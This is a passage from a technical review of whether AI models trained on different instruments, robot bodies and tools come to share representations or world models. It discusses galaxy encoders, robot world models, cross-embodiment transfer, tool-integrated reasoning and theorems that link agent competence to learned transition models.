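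Models that made better predictions also tended to have higher nearest-neighbour scores. This held within families, across families and between instruments, and in the tests between instruments it remained after the researchers controlled for model size. The relationship was weakest between HSC images and DESI spectra, but it still held. That is the most interesting case because a picture and a spectrum have almost no low-level patterns in common. CKA scores had no clear relationship with prediction quality in most of the tests.

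To test whether the physical properties contributed to the agreement, the researchers took 21 pairs of ViT and ConvNeXtv2 models and removed the directions used by the readouts of those properties. Both the nearest-neighbour score and CKA fell in every pair, but removing random directions did not lower them.

The instruments still affected what the models could learn. HSC is better at recording light from young stars, while JWST mainly records light from older, longer-lived ones. As models improved, their estimates of mass and redshift improved faster with JWST images, while those of star formation improved faster with HSC images.

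Some of the similarity between the models' representations came from which galaxies the survey could detect. High mass tended to go with high redshift in these representations, largely because distant galaxies look fainter and telescopes detect only the bright ones, which are usually massive. Models can agree on this pattern without having learned anything about how galaxies form.

### Shared neighbours without a shared readout

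In a follow-up, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, some of the same researchers asked whether a readout trained on one instrument's data works on another's (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026). They examined every layer of 36 models. In all 139 comparisons between instruments, at least one layer showed more agreement about neighbours than chance could explain, even after they corrected for searching many layers.

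They then trained linear readouts for redshift on HSC images and tested them on JWST images of other galaxies, and vice versa. Across 31 models, the readouts reached an average $R^2$ of 0.50 on images from the instrument they were trained on. On images from the other instrument, every $R^2$ was negative, with a median of −1.43, so the readouts did worse than guessing the average redshift every time. Greater alignment didn't predict better transfer.

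A simple shift between instruments can produce a negative $R^2$. Suppose a model represents redshift perfectly with both instruments, but all its JWST vectors sit two standard deviations further along the redshift direction. The distances between galaxies are identical for the two instruments, but the HSC readout is off by two standard deviations for every JWST galaxy, so its $R^2$ is $1-2^2=-3$. Subtracting each instrument's average from its vectors would remove this error. The experiment therefore shows that the two sets of vectors aren't interchangeable as they stand, but it doesn't show that they organise redshift differently. Duraphe and colleagues acknowledge that their test is strict, since they allowed no adjustment to the new instrument.

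Their other results are harder to explain with a shift. Most of the local agreement remained after they statistically removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift. This suggests that those properties account for only part of the agreement, which weakens the claim that physics is the main cause. Two pictures of a galaxy also share its orientation in the sky and any nearby objects in the frame, which could make the pictures' vectors similar without revealing much about the galaxy itself. That explanation wouldn't work for spectra, which contain no picture.

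Choosing a layer by its alignment was also a poor way to find physical information. In all eight tests that moved a readout between two image sources, the best-aligned layer gave worse predictions than the layer the researchers had chosen using known physical properties.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about model size. After accounting for vector length, instrument pair and model family, Duraphe and colleagues found no tendency for larger models to align better at their best layer. They included DINO models and searched all layers, whereas Borrell and colleagues used one standard layer per model, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Together, the studies suggest that size has a modest effect that depends on how one measures it.

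### Optical and radar images of the Earth

Optical satellites such as Sentinel-2 need daylight and a clear sky, while radar satellites such as Sentinel-1 work at night and through cloud. In *DuoJEPA*, Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder per sensor on paired images of the same places, along with a layer that translates each encoder's vectors into the other's space.

The translation found the correct satellite image among 4,000 candidates 77–79% of the time, and a single rotation and change of scale approximated the translation well. The method was also tested on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports.

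Gokmen and colleagues suggest that training the encoders together produced the rotational relationship, because it was much weaker in a control without the translation objective. The close match is therefore little evidence that separately trained radar and optical models would arrange the same places similarly.

Even encoders trained together benefit from keeping some information separate. *CroCoMAE* (2026) divides each encoder's vector into a part that radar and optical images share and a part that they don't. On one data set, increasing the shared part from 70% to 90% of the vector lowered the radar encoder's classification score by about five points.

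## Predictive models and robots with different encoders and bodies

None of the models compared so far takes an action as input. They describe a photograph, a caption or a galaxy, whereas a robot also has to predict what will happen if it pushes a mug. Comparing models that predict the effects of actions therefore comes closer to comparing world models.

### How an action-conditioned world model works

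An action-conditioned world model has two main parts. The encoder $\phi$ turns each camera image $o_t$ into vectors, $z_t=\phi(o_t)$. The predictor $\psi$ takes the vectors and actions up to the present and predicts the vectors of the next image. Training adjusts the predictor to minimise the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \psi(z_{\le t},a_{\le t})-z_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a robot photographs a mug, pushes it and photographs it again. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted vectors for the second photograph and the vectors that the encoder produces from it. The model doesn't have to generate the photograph itself, so its predictions can omit any detail that the encoder leaves out. Developers often freeze the encoder so that it can't learn to give every image the same vectors, which would make prediction trivial.

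A robot can use such a model to plan. A search program proposes many sequences of actions, and the predictor predicts the outcome of each one step by step, using each prediction as input for the next. The robot then carries out the start of the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the vectors of a goal image. Errors build up over the steps, so planning is a harder test of the predictor than a single prediction.

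### Different encoders for the same camera

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict makes models more alike. They trained one predictor design, a six-layer transformer, on frozen encoders from four families. Three of the families are transformers: DINOv2, used in four sizes, which learned from images alone; SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text; and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The fourth, ResNet, is a convolutional network. The five simulated environments were two navigation tasks, a pushing task, one with a rope and one with a pile of loose grains.

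They took the best planner overall, the model with the smallest DINOv2 encoder, as a reference. At five points in training, they computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score between the internal states of its predictor and those of every other model's predictor. In most environments, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became clearly more similar to the reference. Those built on larger DINOv2 encoders were similar to it from the start, and their scores rose less. The ResNet predictor's score stayed near a low baseline.

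Some of this similarity could have come from the encoders, which already agreed to some extent. But the score was usually lower for the predictors' states after one pass through the training data than for the encoders' outputs, and it often rose again by the tenth pass. During the rise, the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders, and with the rope and the grains they often became less like them. Training therefore seems to have produced new agreement, though it is less clear that this agreement is about how the world works. Every predictor also received the same actions, so their states may have become more alike simply as they learned to use that input.

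When Li and colleagues trained the models for up to 50 passes, the transformer-based models stayed closer to the reference than ResNet did, but their agreement scores rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and environment.

Poor planning doesn't fully explain why the model with the ResNet encoder differed from the others. In the maze, it reached the goal in 76% of trials, slightly more often than the models with the three larger DINOv2 encoders (72–74%), yet its states were the least similar to the reference. Li and colleagues attribute the low similarity to ResNet's architecture, which is plausible, but with only one ResNet they can't separate the effect of convolution from those of the encoder's size and earlier training.

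They also stitched predictors together, joining the first three layers of one to the last three of another and training only small nonlinear maps at the join and the output. They then used the hybrids to plan in the two navigation environments. They left out ResNet because its output did not fit the join.

| First half | Second half | Success in the maze | Success in the wall task |
|---|---|---|---|
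| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The complete DINOv2 and SigLIP models both had a success rate of 1.00 in the maze, and had rates of 0.90 and 0.86 respectively in the wall task. The complete MAE model reached 0.88 in the maze and 0.56 in the wall task. Li and colleagues score each hybrid by dividing its success rate by the product of the two original models' rates. This method favours hybrids of weak models, because if two models each succeed half the time, a hybrid that succeeds a quarter of the time gets a perfect score.

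They attribute the failures when MAE supplies the first half to its weaker planning in the wall task, since a map can't supply information that the first half lacks. But MAE's own second half succeeds in 56% of trials using the same first half, so some of the information must be there. The trained map probably failed to turn it into a form that the other models could use.

None of the hybrids has an untrained first half. Testing one that did would show how much the maps achieve by themselves. Smith and colleagues' networks that classified clustered noise are a reason to include this control, although planning over several steps is much harder than sorting inputs into ten classes.

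All the predictors received the same camera images and actions, but their encoders had learned different things beforehand. The experiment is fairly good evidence that training on a shared prediction task can partly override differences in earlier training, but it doesn't show what would happen if one model had a camera and another had a touch sensor.

### What an action can reveal

Learning to predict the results of actions could make models with different sensors more alike, because an action can reveal a property that no single image shows. Two hypothetical mugs look identical, but one is hollow and the other solid. The same push moves the hollow mug 30 cm and the solid one 10 cm. A robot with a camera and a force sensor can tell them apart as soon as it touches them, while a robot with only a camera has to see how the mug moves. Until then, if the two mugs are equally common, the prediction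 that minimises the camera-only robot's expected squared error is 20 cm, which is wrong for both mugs.

After one push, the camera has recorded how far the mug moved. A predictor that uses this record can correctly predict the result of the second push, but only if its internal state records which mug is heavy. Both robots then represent weight, although a photograph of a mug doesn't show it. Before the first push, the robots differ in their state estimates, but they may have the same model of how heavy things move.

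This doesn't work for every property, since a robot can't learn a mug's colour by touch. So adding a sensor could either let a robot learn sooner what it would have learned by acting, or give it information its other sensors could never provide.

A controlled test would train the same predictor on the same recordings with and without the force readings. Researchers could then check how well they can read weight from its states before and after the first contact, and whether the objects' nearest neighbours change. If both versions represented weight equally well after contact, the sensor would mainly have changed when the predictor represents weight.

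### Neighbours in images and neighbours in movement

Robots differ in their bodies as well as their sensors. In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) treat a robot's movement as another projection of the world, alongside images and text. They predict that more capable robot models will represent two situations similarly when they call for similar movements.

Photographs of two different kitchens, each with the instruction "close the drawer", should be encoded close together because the arm makes nearly the same push in both. Two photographs of the same kitchen should be encoded further apart if one comes with "close the drawer" and the other with "pick up the cup".

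The researchers took recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. They gave a model one camera frame from each recording, together with the written instruction, and averaged the model's output vectors to get the sensory representation. The motor representation was the recorded path of the gripper over the next few steps, including its position, its orientation and how far it was open. When comparing two paths, they stretched them in time so that slow and fast versions of a movement counted as similar. They then measured how much each recording's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two representations, using a version of the CKNNA score from the chemistry comparisons.

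They correlated this score with how often each model completed its tasks. The models included vision-language-action models, which turn an image and an instruction into robot commands, and world action models, which get their commands from a video generator.

| Models | Number | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models | 12 | 0.717 |
| Vision-language models, scored before robot training | 8 | 0.681 |
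| World action models | 6 | 0.718 |
| Models tested on physical robots | 5 | 0.831 |

The result for 12 models is the best supported, with a 95% interval from 0.436 to 0.912. But five of the 12 are variants from one project, and without them the correlation falls to 0.526 and is no longer statistically significant. The correlation for physical robots is the highest but the least well supported. It uses paths of 110 steps, which Xie and colleagues label exploratory. With the seven steps they had specified in advance, the correlation is 0.429.

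Recordings from one robot arm can apparently substitute for recordings from another. The 12 models' success was measured in a simulation of a WidowX arm, but recordings from a Franka arm, which has different joints, gave almost the same correlation as recordings from a WidowX.

Xie and colleagues also tested three models that control two arms on both matching and mismatched recordings. The correlation was 0.999 with two-armed recordings and 0.246 with single-armed ones, and they conclude that the score responds to the arrangement of the arms. But with only three models, unrelated numbers produce a correlation above 0.7 about a quarter of the time, and across all six world action models the correlation with two-armed recordings was only 0.718. The two sets of recordings also described movement differently, one by joint positions and the other by the gripper's path. The drop is in the expected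 direction but is very weak evidence that the difference in bodies caused it.

The scores are low. At the main setting, the 12 models scored between 0.017 and 0.036, where close agreement would give a value near 1. The model with the lowest score completed 48% of its tasks, more than four models with higher scores did. So the better models tend to be organised slightly more by upcoming movement, but none is organised mainly by it.

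In simulations with about ten episodes of each of 50 tasks, the scores were much higher, at 0.47 to 0.56 for the best layer. But the vectors of the written instructions alone scored 0.33 to 0.47, so much of the agreement may only reflect which episodes belong to the same task. Image and language models also share this kind of coarse structure.

Some of the alignment comes from robot training. The average score was 0.020 for vision-language models before this training and 0.028 for the 12 robot models. Of two otherwise matched models, the one whose image encoder was frozen during robot training had a 41% lower score and 40% lower task success. This fits the idea that control requires a different arrangement of images. But it isn't a case of separate systems arriving at the same arrangement, because the recorded paths are data rather than a second model's representation, and robot training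 rewards the model for predicting such paths.

A well-organised encoder also matters less when a robot has more demonstrations to learn from. Among 14 frozen image encoders, the correlation between the encoder's score and the robot's success was 0.677 when the robots learned from very few demonstrations and 0.236 when they learned from the most.

### Words learned through action

Movement can also shape how a system represents language. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a small agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms containing coloured boxes, balls and keys. The agent saw the nearby part of the grid and received an instruction such as "pick up the blue key". It learned to copy a program that could already carry out the instructions, and succeeded in 85–95% of trials. Its word vectors started without any meaning, so they reflected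 only what helped the agent choose actions.

The researchers then gave the same 108 instructions to the agent's language component, several language models and the text encoders of two image-text models. For each pair of models, they measured how much the 15 nearest neighbours of each instruction overlapped. They report an overlap of 0.70 to 0.73 between the agent and the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, though their table gives 0.68 to 0.70. The overlap among the language models was 0.83 to 0.93. Unrelated models would score about 0.14.

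Agreement was much lower for smaller numbers of neighbours.

| Neighbours compared | Overlap between the agent and the three language models | Overlap if they agreed only on a group of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.71 |

The last column shows $k/21$, the average overlap for $k$ neighbours if two models had the same 21 nearest neighbours for each instruction but ranked them in random order. The observed overlaps follow this pattern almost exactly. The agent and the language models therefore seem to agree on broad groups of instructions but hardly at all on the order within them.

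Shared wording could produce groups of about this size. The 108 instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others and its colour with another 17. A program that only counted words would also place such instructions close together. Milano and Nolfi compared their results with random vectors and with shuffled instructions. Both controls destroy the pattern of shared words, so a word-count baseline would be more informative.

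The results for other models support this suspicion. The overlap with the agent was only 0.35 for BERT, a language model, and 0.31 for CLIP's text encoder. If action and language led to a common meaning, BERT's overlap should have been higher. The method may explain part of the difference. For Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, the researchers averaged the vectors of all the words, which makes sentences with many words in common more alike. For BERT, they used a single summary vector.

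The experiment shows that an agent can learn a rough grouping of instructions from images and actions, without any other text. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the vocabulary is small and the world very simple. Agreement on new phrasings, such as "fetch the blue key", would be better evidence of shared meaning than agreement on 108 sentences built from the same few words.

### Why pooling data from different robots can hurt

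Combining recordings from many robots and people would give a robot model more data to learn from, but this is difficult because different robots' actions are represented differently. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RynnWorld-Latent* that robots differ in their number of joints, their coordinate conventions and how often they receive commands, and that videos of people have no robot commands at all. The same number in the third position of a command might raise one robot's arm and turn another's wrist.

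Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, compared two ways of representing the actions of different bodies for a shared predictor. In the explicit version, a separate small network for each type of body turned commands or hand movements into a vector for the predictor. The vectors from different bodies ended up in separate regions, even when the researchers used one network for all of them. When a humanoid's hand and a robot gripper both moved to the right, the predictor received unrelated inputs. It therefore had to learn separately for each body that a pushed cup slides, and a third robot could not benefit from what it had learned.

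The alternative is to define an action by its visible effect. One network looks at the images before and after a movement and summarises the change as a latent action $z_t$. The predictor uses this summary to predict the second image from the first:

$$z_t=\mathrm{IDM}(x_t,x_{t+1}),\qquad \hat{x}_{t+1}=\mathrm{FDM}(x_t,z_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the encoded image, IDM stands for inverse dynamics model and FDM for forward dynamics model. If a human hand and a gripper both move to the right, both can now have a similar $z_t$. (This $z_t$ stands for an action, unlike the image vectors above.)

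To make the IDM less likely to copy the whole second image into $z_t$, Huang and colleagues altered the images differently for the two networks, so that a copy would no longer match. They also required a third network to recover the recorded movement from $z_t$ and the first image. When a robot is planning, the second image doesn't exist yet, so they trained another small network to turn a new robot's commands into latent actions.

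Both versions were trained on videos of people, a two-armed humanoid and a single Franka arm, then adapted to a simulated robot with two Franka arms and human-like hands. A separate robot model generated 500 action sequences for picking up an object and putting it down, and the world model helped choose among them.

| Method for choosing actions | Average success |
|---|---|
| Average of all proposals, no world model | 0.17 |
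| Explicit actions, trained only on the new robot | 0.18 |
| Explicit actions, first trained on the three other bodies | 0.15 |
| Latent actions, first trained on the three other bodies | 0.22 |

Huang and colleagues describe the increase in success rate from 0.15 to 0.22 as a 46.7% improvement. In absolute terms, it is seven percentage points, and the robot still usually failed the task. Pooling explicit actions lowered the success rate from 0.18 to 0.15, a drop about the size of the variation between runs.

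Pooling data from the other bodies did improve the explicit model's predictions of future images on standard measures of image quality, but this did not help the robot choose better actions. A prediction can show the kitchen accurately and still misplace a fingertip, an error that affects few pixels but determines whether the robot lifts the object.

As the training data grew from people alone to all three bodies, success rose for the version with latent actions and fell for the version with explicit actions. The amount of data also grew in this comparison, so Huang and colleagues repeated it with a fixed total, going from two bodies to three, and found the same contrast. When the researchers added more data from the same three bodies, both versions improved, so the different kinds of actions seem to have caused the explicit version's decline.

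They also tested a different image encoder on five new tasks in another simulation. The latent version succeeded in 92.0% of 125 trials and the explicit version in 82.4%. They have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

Zhao and colleagues use latent actions on a much larger scale, training a video model on about 6,190 hours of human, robot and simulated activity from 23 data sets. Their latent action has a separate part for camera movement, because moving a head-mounted camera can change the whole image while the hands stay still. They can replace the body in the first frame of a video, keep the latent actions and generate a video in which the new body makes a similar movement. They offer only selected examples as evidence that the videos follow the actions, but adding generated data improved robots' success rates in their tests.

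### Alignment that emerges and alignment that training imposes

Latent actions show that one model can represent different bodies in a shared way when its developers design it to, but not that separately trained robot models would arrive at the same representation.

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the latent actions for people, the humanoid and the Franka arm all overlapped when training included the network that recovers recorded movements. When the researchers removed that network, the latent actions for people and the humanoid still overlapped, but those for the Franka arm formed a separate group. The videos of people and the humanoid came from head-mounted cameras, while those of the Franka arm came from a camera to one side, and the researchers suspect that the latent actions had started to depend on the camera's view. The body could also be responsible, since people and the humanoid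 both have two arms. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

*UniLatent* (2026) more cleanly compares existing similarity with similarity that training adds. A robot policy learned three tasks from demonstrations with a Franka arm, then controlled two other arms, an xArm and a Sawyer. All three arms accepted the same kind of command, to move the gripper to a given position, and the camera stayed in the same place, so the main change for the policy was a different arm in the picture.

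In one version, the policy received all images through the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. In the other, the researchers trained the encoder for the Franka images to match the vectors DINOv2 produced for images of the new arm. They used over 100,000 pairs of simulated images in which the two arms held their grippers in the same position.

| Task | Same frozen encoder, xArm / Sawyer | Encoder trained to match, xArm / Sawyer |
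|---|---|---|
| Close a box lid | 40% / 16% | 93% / 81% |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 3% / 0% | 65% / 51% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 11% / 1% | 89% / 77% |

With the Franka arm itself, both versions succeeded in 89–97% of trials. Although DINOv2 had learned from a great many images, its vectors still depended too much on which arm was in view. It may still have arranged the scenes the same way for each arm, since a constant shift in the vectors could be enough to make a policy fail, as with the two telescopes. But whatever similarity existed beforehand was not directly usable.

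Less direct ways of encouraging alignment also help. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* that models trained on pooled data from many robots often did little better than models trained only on the target robot. Their own model learned to predict, alongside its actions, things that mean the same for every body: boxes around the relevant objects, short descriptions such as "move left and down", and the path that the gripper would trace across the image. Predicting the path generally helped most.

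On all but one of the simulated tasks, this extra training raised success by 5% overall when the model had data only from the target robot, and by 19% when it also had 3,000 demonstrations per task from three other robots. For two target robots with a familiar gripper, training with the other robots' data often matched or exceeded training on 900 demonstrations from the target robot itself. Data from other robots can therefore substitute for a robot's own, though here it took over three times as much. For a Franka arm with a gripper that was absent from the earlier data, performance remained well below what training on the arm's own demonstrations achieved.

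The best candidate for emergent alignment comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), trained robot models on recordings of people and tested them in four situations that appeared only in those recordings. The human data helped only when the model had first trained on a large and varied enough set of robot data. Physical Intelligence compares this to abilities that appear in language models only above a certain size.

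One would expect such a threshold if a model trained on varied robot data learned to represent movements in a way that also fits human hands. But better performance is only indirect evidence of this, because a model could learn from a person which object to pick up and where to put it without representing the person's hand and its own gripper in the same way.

The amount of robot data a model needs may also depend on the setting. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* that a limited number of human demonstrations nearly doubled a robot's performance in unfamiliar environments, even when robot data was scarce. They work at Scale, which published the result on its own site. The demonstrations may mainly have added a greater variety of places and objects, which would help a robot even if it learned nothing from how the people moved.

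## Language models that use different tools

A developer can give a language model a new tool by adding a description of it to the model's input, whereas changing a robot's sensors or joints takes engineering. The tool can change the information in the model's context, the actions the system can take and, if developers later train the model on the tool's results, the model's weights. A thermometer mainly adds information, while a smart plug that switches on a heater adds an action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of feedback for AI agents, similarly distinguishes feedback that only informs an agent's next decision from feedback that changes its parameters.

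### Two copies of one model

Suppose two copies of a model that accepts text and images watch over a kitchen on a winter night. One copy receives thermometer readings and the other receives camera frames. At the start, both put the probability that all is well at 80%, that the window is open at 10%, and that the boiler has stopped at 10%. Both also expect the temperature to fall two degrees in ten minutes with probability 0.025 if all is well, 0.5 if the window is open and 0.3 if the boiler has stopped. The temperature then falls two degrees, and the camera shows a closed window. Bayes' rule gives these state estimates:

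| | All is well | Window open | Boiler stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any readings | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Copy with the thermometer | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Copy with the camera | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| A copy with both | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The thermometer copy's best guess is that a window is open, and the camera copy's is that nothing is wrong. A copy with both tools would suspect the boiler. Every copy uses the same general knowledge of how kitchens cool, so the copies share one world model but have different state estimates. Pasting the thermometer reading into the camera copy's context, and the camera frame into the thermometer copy's, would remove the disagreement.

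The two copies' internal vectors for "the kitchen" will differ, because each copy computes them from everything in its context. A researcher who compared those vectors might conclude that the copies had different world models. But if the tool results were removed and both copies were given the same inputs, every alignment score between them would be 1.

Now suppose developers train each copy on a year of its own records to predict the next reading or frame. The thermometer copy would learn how fast the kitchen cools and how often the boiler runs. The camera copy would learn how sunlight moves across the floor. The copies could also come to represent familiar things differently. The thermometer copy might place a kettle near an oven, since both warm the room, while the camera copy might place it near a teapot, which looks similar. Either copy could lose knowledge that doesn't help it predict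 its own records.

The two copies need not diverge about everything. The camera copy can learn that an open window cools the room, because it sees people come in and put on jumpers when the window is open. Training also changes a model least where its predictions are already good, and both copies were trained on a lot of text about kettles and windows before they had any tools.

### Actions and affordances

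The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" in 1977 for the possibilities of action that an environment offers an agent. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned this idea into a definition for reinforcement learning. Each action $a$ has an intent $I_a$, which gives the outcomes the action should produce from each state $s$. State $s$ affords action $a$ if the intended outcomes are close enough to the real ones:

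$$d\big(I_a(s),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\epsilon .$$

Here $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the intent of switching on the heater is a warm kitchen within an hour. The heater achieves this with probability 0.95 if the window is shut and 0.3 if it is open, so the distances are 0.05 and 0.7. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, heating is an affordance only when the window is shut.

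An agent can then learn a partial model, which predicts the results of afforded actions and treats all other actions as impossible. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, planning with such a model loses at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{AF}|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\right)$$

compared with the best possible policy. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards, and $n$ measures the amount of data. $|\mathcal{AF}|$ counts the afforded pairs of states and actions, and $|\Pi|$ counts the policies they allow. Covering more actions makes the term under the square root larger, and more data makes it smaller. With little data, an agent may therefore plan better with a partial model than with an attempt at a complete one.

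If one copy of a language model controls a kitchen's heater and another controls its window, they have reason to learn different partial models of the kitchen. But a copy's tools limit which actions its world model covers more than which facts it needs. Although the copy with the heater can't move the window, it still has to represent whether the window is open, because that determines whether heating works.

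### What a competent agent must have learned

Affordances concern what an agent can leave out. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about what it can't. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ steps or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Then the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the environment's transition probabilities $P$, with error

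$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The proof offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals and notes which it pursues. In a hypothetical example, the agent must choose between having a heater warm the kitchen on at most $r$ of 50 attempts and having it do so on more than $r$. If the true probability of warming the kitchen is 0.7 per attempt, a competent agent changes its preference at around $r = 35$, and 35/50 recovers the 0.7. An observer who saw enough of these choices could reconstruct how the kitchen behaves.

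For a transition with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of $\delta = 0.1$, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 when goals have up to 51 steps and 0.03 when they have up to 501. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training. If two agents meet its conditions in the same environment with the same actions, both estimates are close to the true probability and therefore to each other. This supports shared world models more directly than the co-occurrence argument behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because the theorem concerns the effects of actions.

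The conditions are strict. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent must observe its state fully, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. An environment where a mug can break permanently violates the last condition. Some violations may not matter much in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

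Of the theorem's conditions, full observation matters most when agents use different tools, because neither a thermometer nor a camera reveals the whole state of a kitchen. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond fully observed environments and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model of their environment. But two agents whose tools reveal different hidden variables have no common list of states on which to compare their transition probabilities.

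The theorem also allows agents to differ about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at 51 steps and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.021, about twice the probability. One competent agent could therefore treat the event as impossible while another expects it three times as often as it happens. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no transition model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind contain no information about the transition probabilities.

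### Different actions and different goals

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, combine the theorem with affordances. They show that an agent competent at long tasks must encode a partial world model, accurate for the actions available to it. If the agent usually comes within $\zeta$ of the best possible success rate on tasks of up to $n$ steps, the typical scale of the error is

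$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}},$$

or about 0.08 for $\zeta = 0.1$ and $n = 50$. The guarantee doesn't extend to actions that the agent can't take.

Suppose one copy of the kitchen model controls the heater and the window, and another controls the window and the blinds. If both observe the kitchen fully and are competent at long tasks, both must encode what happens when the window moves. Only the first must encode the effects of the heater, and only the second must encode the effects of the blinds. If waiting counts as an action, both must also encode how the kitchen cools when left alone. The two copies must then both encode the effects of the actions they share and how the kitchen changes on its own.

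Khetarpal and colleagues used a pretrained language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks and a budget of four search simulations, a search over all actions never found a rewarding state and scored 0. The score was 3.75 when the language model first listed the feasible actions and the search covered only those, and 5.0 when a program supplied correct lists. These scores are averages over four runs. Restricting the actions made the predictions more useful, but the experiment doesn't show that the language model's knowledge was partial in the way the theorem describes.

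An agent's goals can also allow different world models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps making good decisions after someone changes its environment in a known way. A causal model covers the effects of interventions as well as correlations. The learned model is exact in almost all cases if the agent's decisions are optimal. When decisions are slightly worse, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links. The proof covers tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as forecasting, and it requires good decisions under changes to every environmental variable.

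The causal model only has to include variables that affect the agent's success. Suppose one copy of the kitchen model forecasts whether the pipes will freeze, and another forecasts whether the herbs on the windowsill will get enough light. Weather affects both outcomes, so both copies must model it. If the boiler affects only the pipes and the blinds affect only the herbs, the first copy could be perfectly robust at its task without modeling the blinds, and the second without modeling the boiler.

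None of these theorems describes how an agent represents its model. Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices, not its internal vectors, and they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Two agents could encode the same probabilities in entirely different ways. The theorems don't guarantee even a shared readout, one of the five senses of sharing, because there may be no simple function that recovers the probabilities from the agents' vectors.

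### Solutions that only a tool can reach

A tool can make a system much more capable without any change to the model. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove this for a language model with and without access to an external program. Suppose that solving a problem requires the output of a black box that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input. A model that can call the black box gets the string for certain, while a model without it has to guess. If $y^*$ is a solution containing the string, then

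$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*)=p_{\text{tool}}(y^*)\cdot 2^{-m}.$$

With 20 bits, the model without the tool is about a million times less likely to produce the solution. The proof assumes the same underlying language model on both sides, so the whole difference comes from the tool. The thermometer case is much like this, because a model can't work out how warm a particular kitchen is tonight from general knowledge of kitchens.

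Lin and Xu also consider solutions that a model could in principle write out in words. A program to check ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), while checking them one by one in prose takes at least ten million tokens. So for any limit on length, some strategies are practical only with a program.

Researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 512 hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. The version with a Python interpreter solved problems that the text-only version never solved, amounting to 15.4% of the set, and failed on 1.8% that the text-only version did solve. These figures don't isolate the interpreter's effect, because the version with the tool had received reinforcement learning and the text-only version in this comparison had not.

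In another experiment, Lin and Xu trained the model to run code earlier. Training collapsed when they added a reward bonus for early code, so they instead gave correct answers more weight in the model's updates if the model had run code early. The average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on the test problems did not change by a statistically significant amount. Training can evidently change how a model uses a tool substantially without making it better at the task, so a change in tool use is weak evidence of a change in what the model knows about mathematics.

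### Learning how an undocumented tool behaves

A model can use a tool well only if it can predict roughly what the tool will do. Developers normally supply that knowledge in a written description. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured these descriptions to see whether GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could learn how the tools behaved by using them. After each round of attempts, an editor model read the record of those attempts and rewrote the descriptions. The system stored what it learned in these descriptions, without changing any model's weights.

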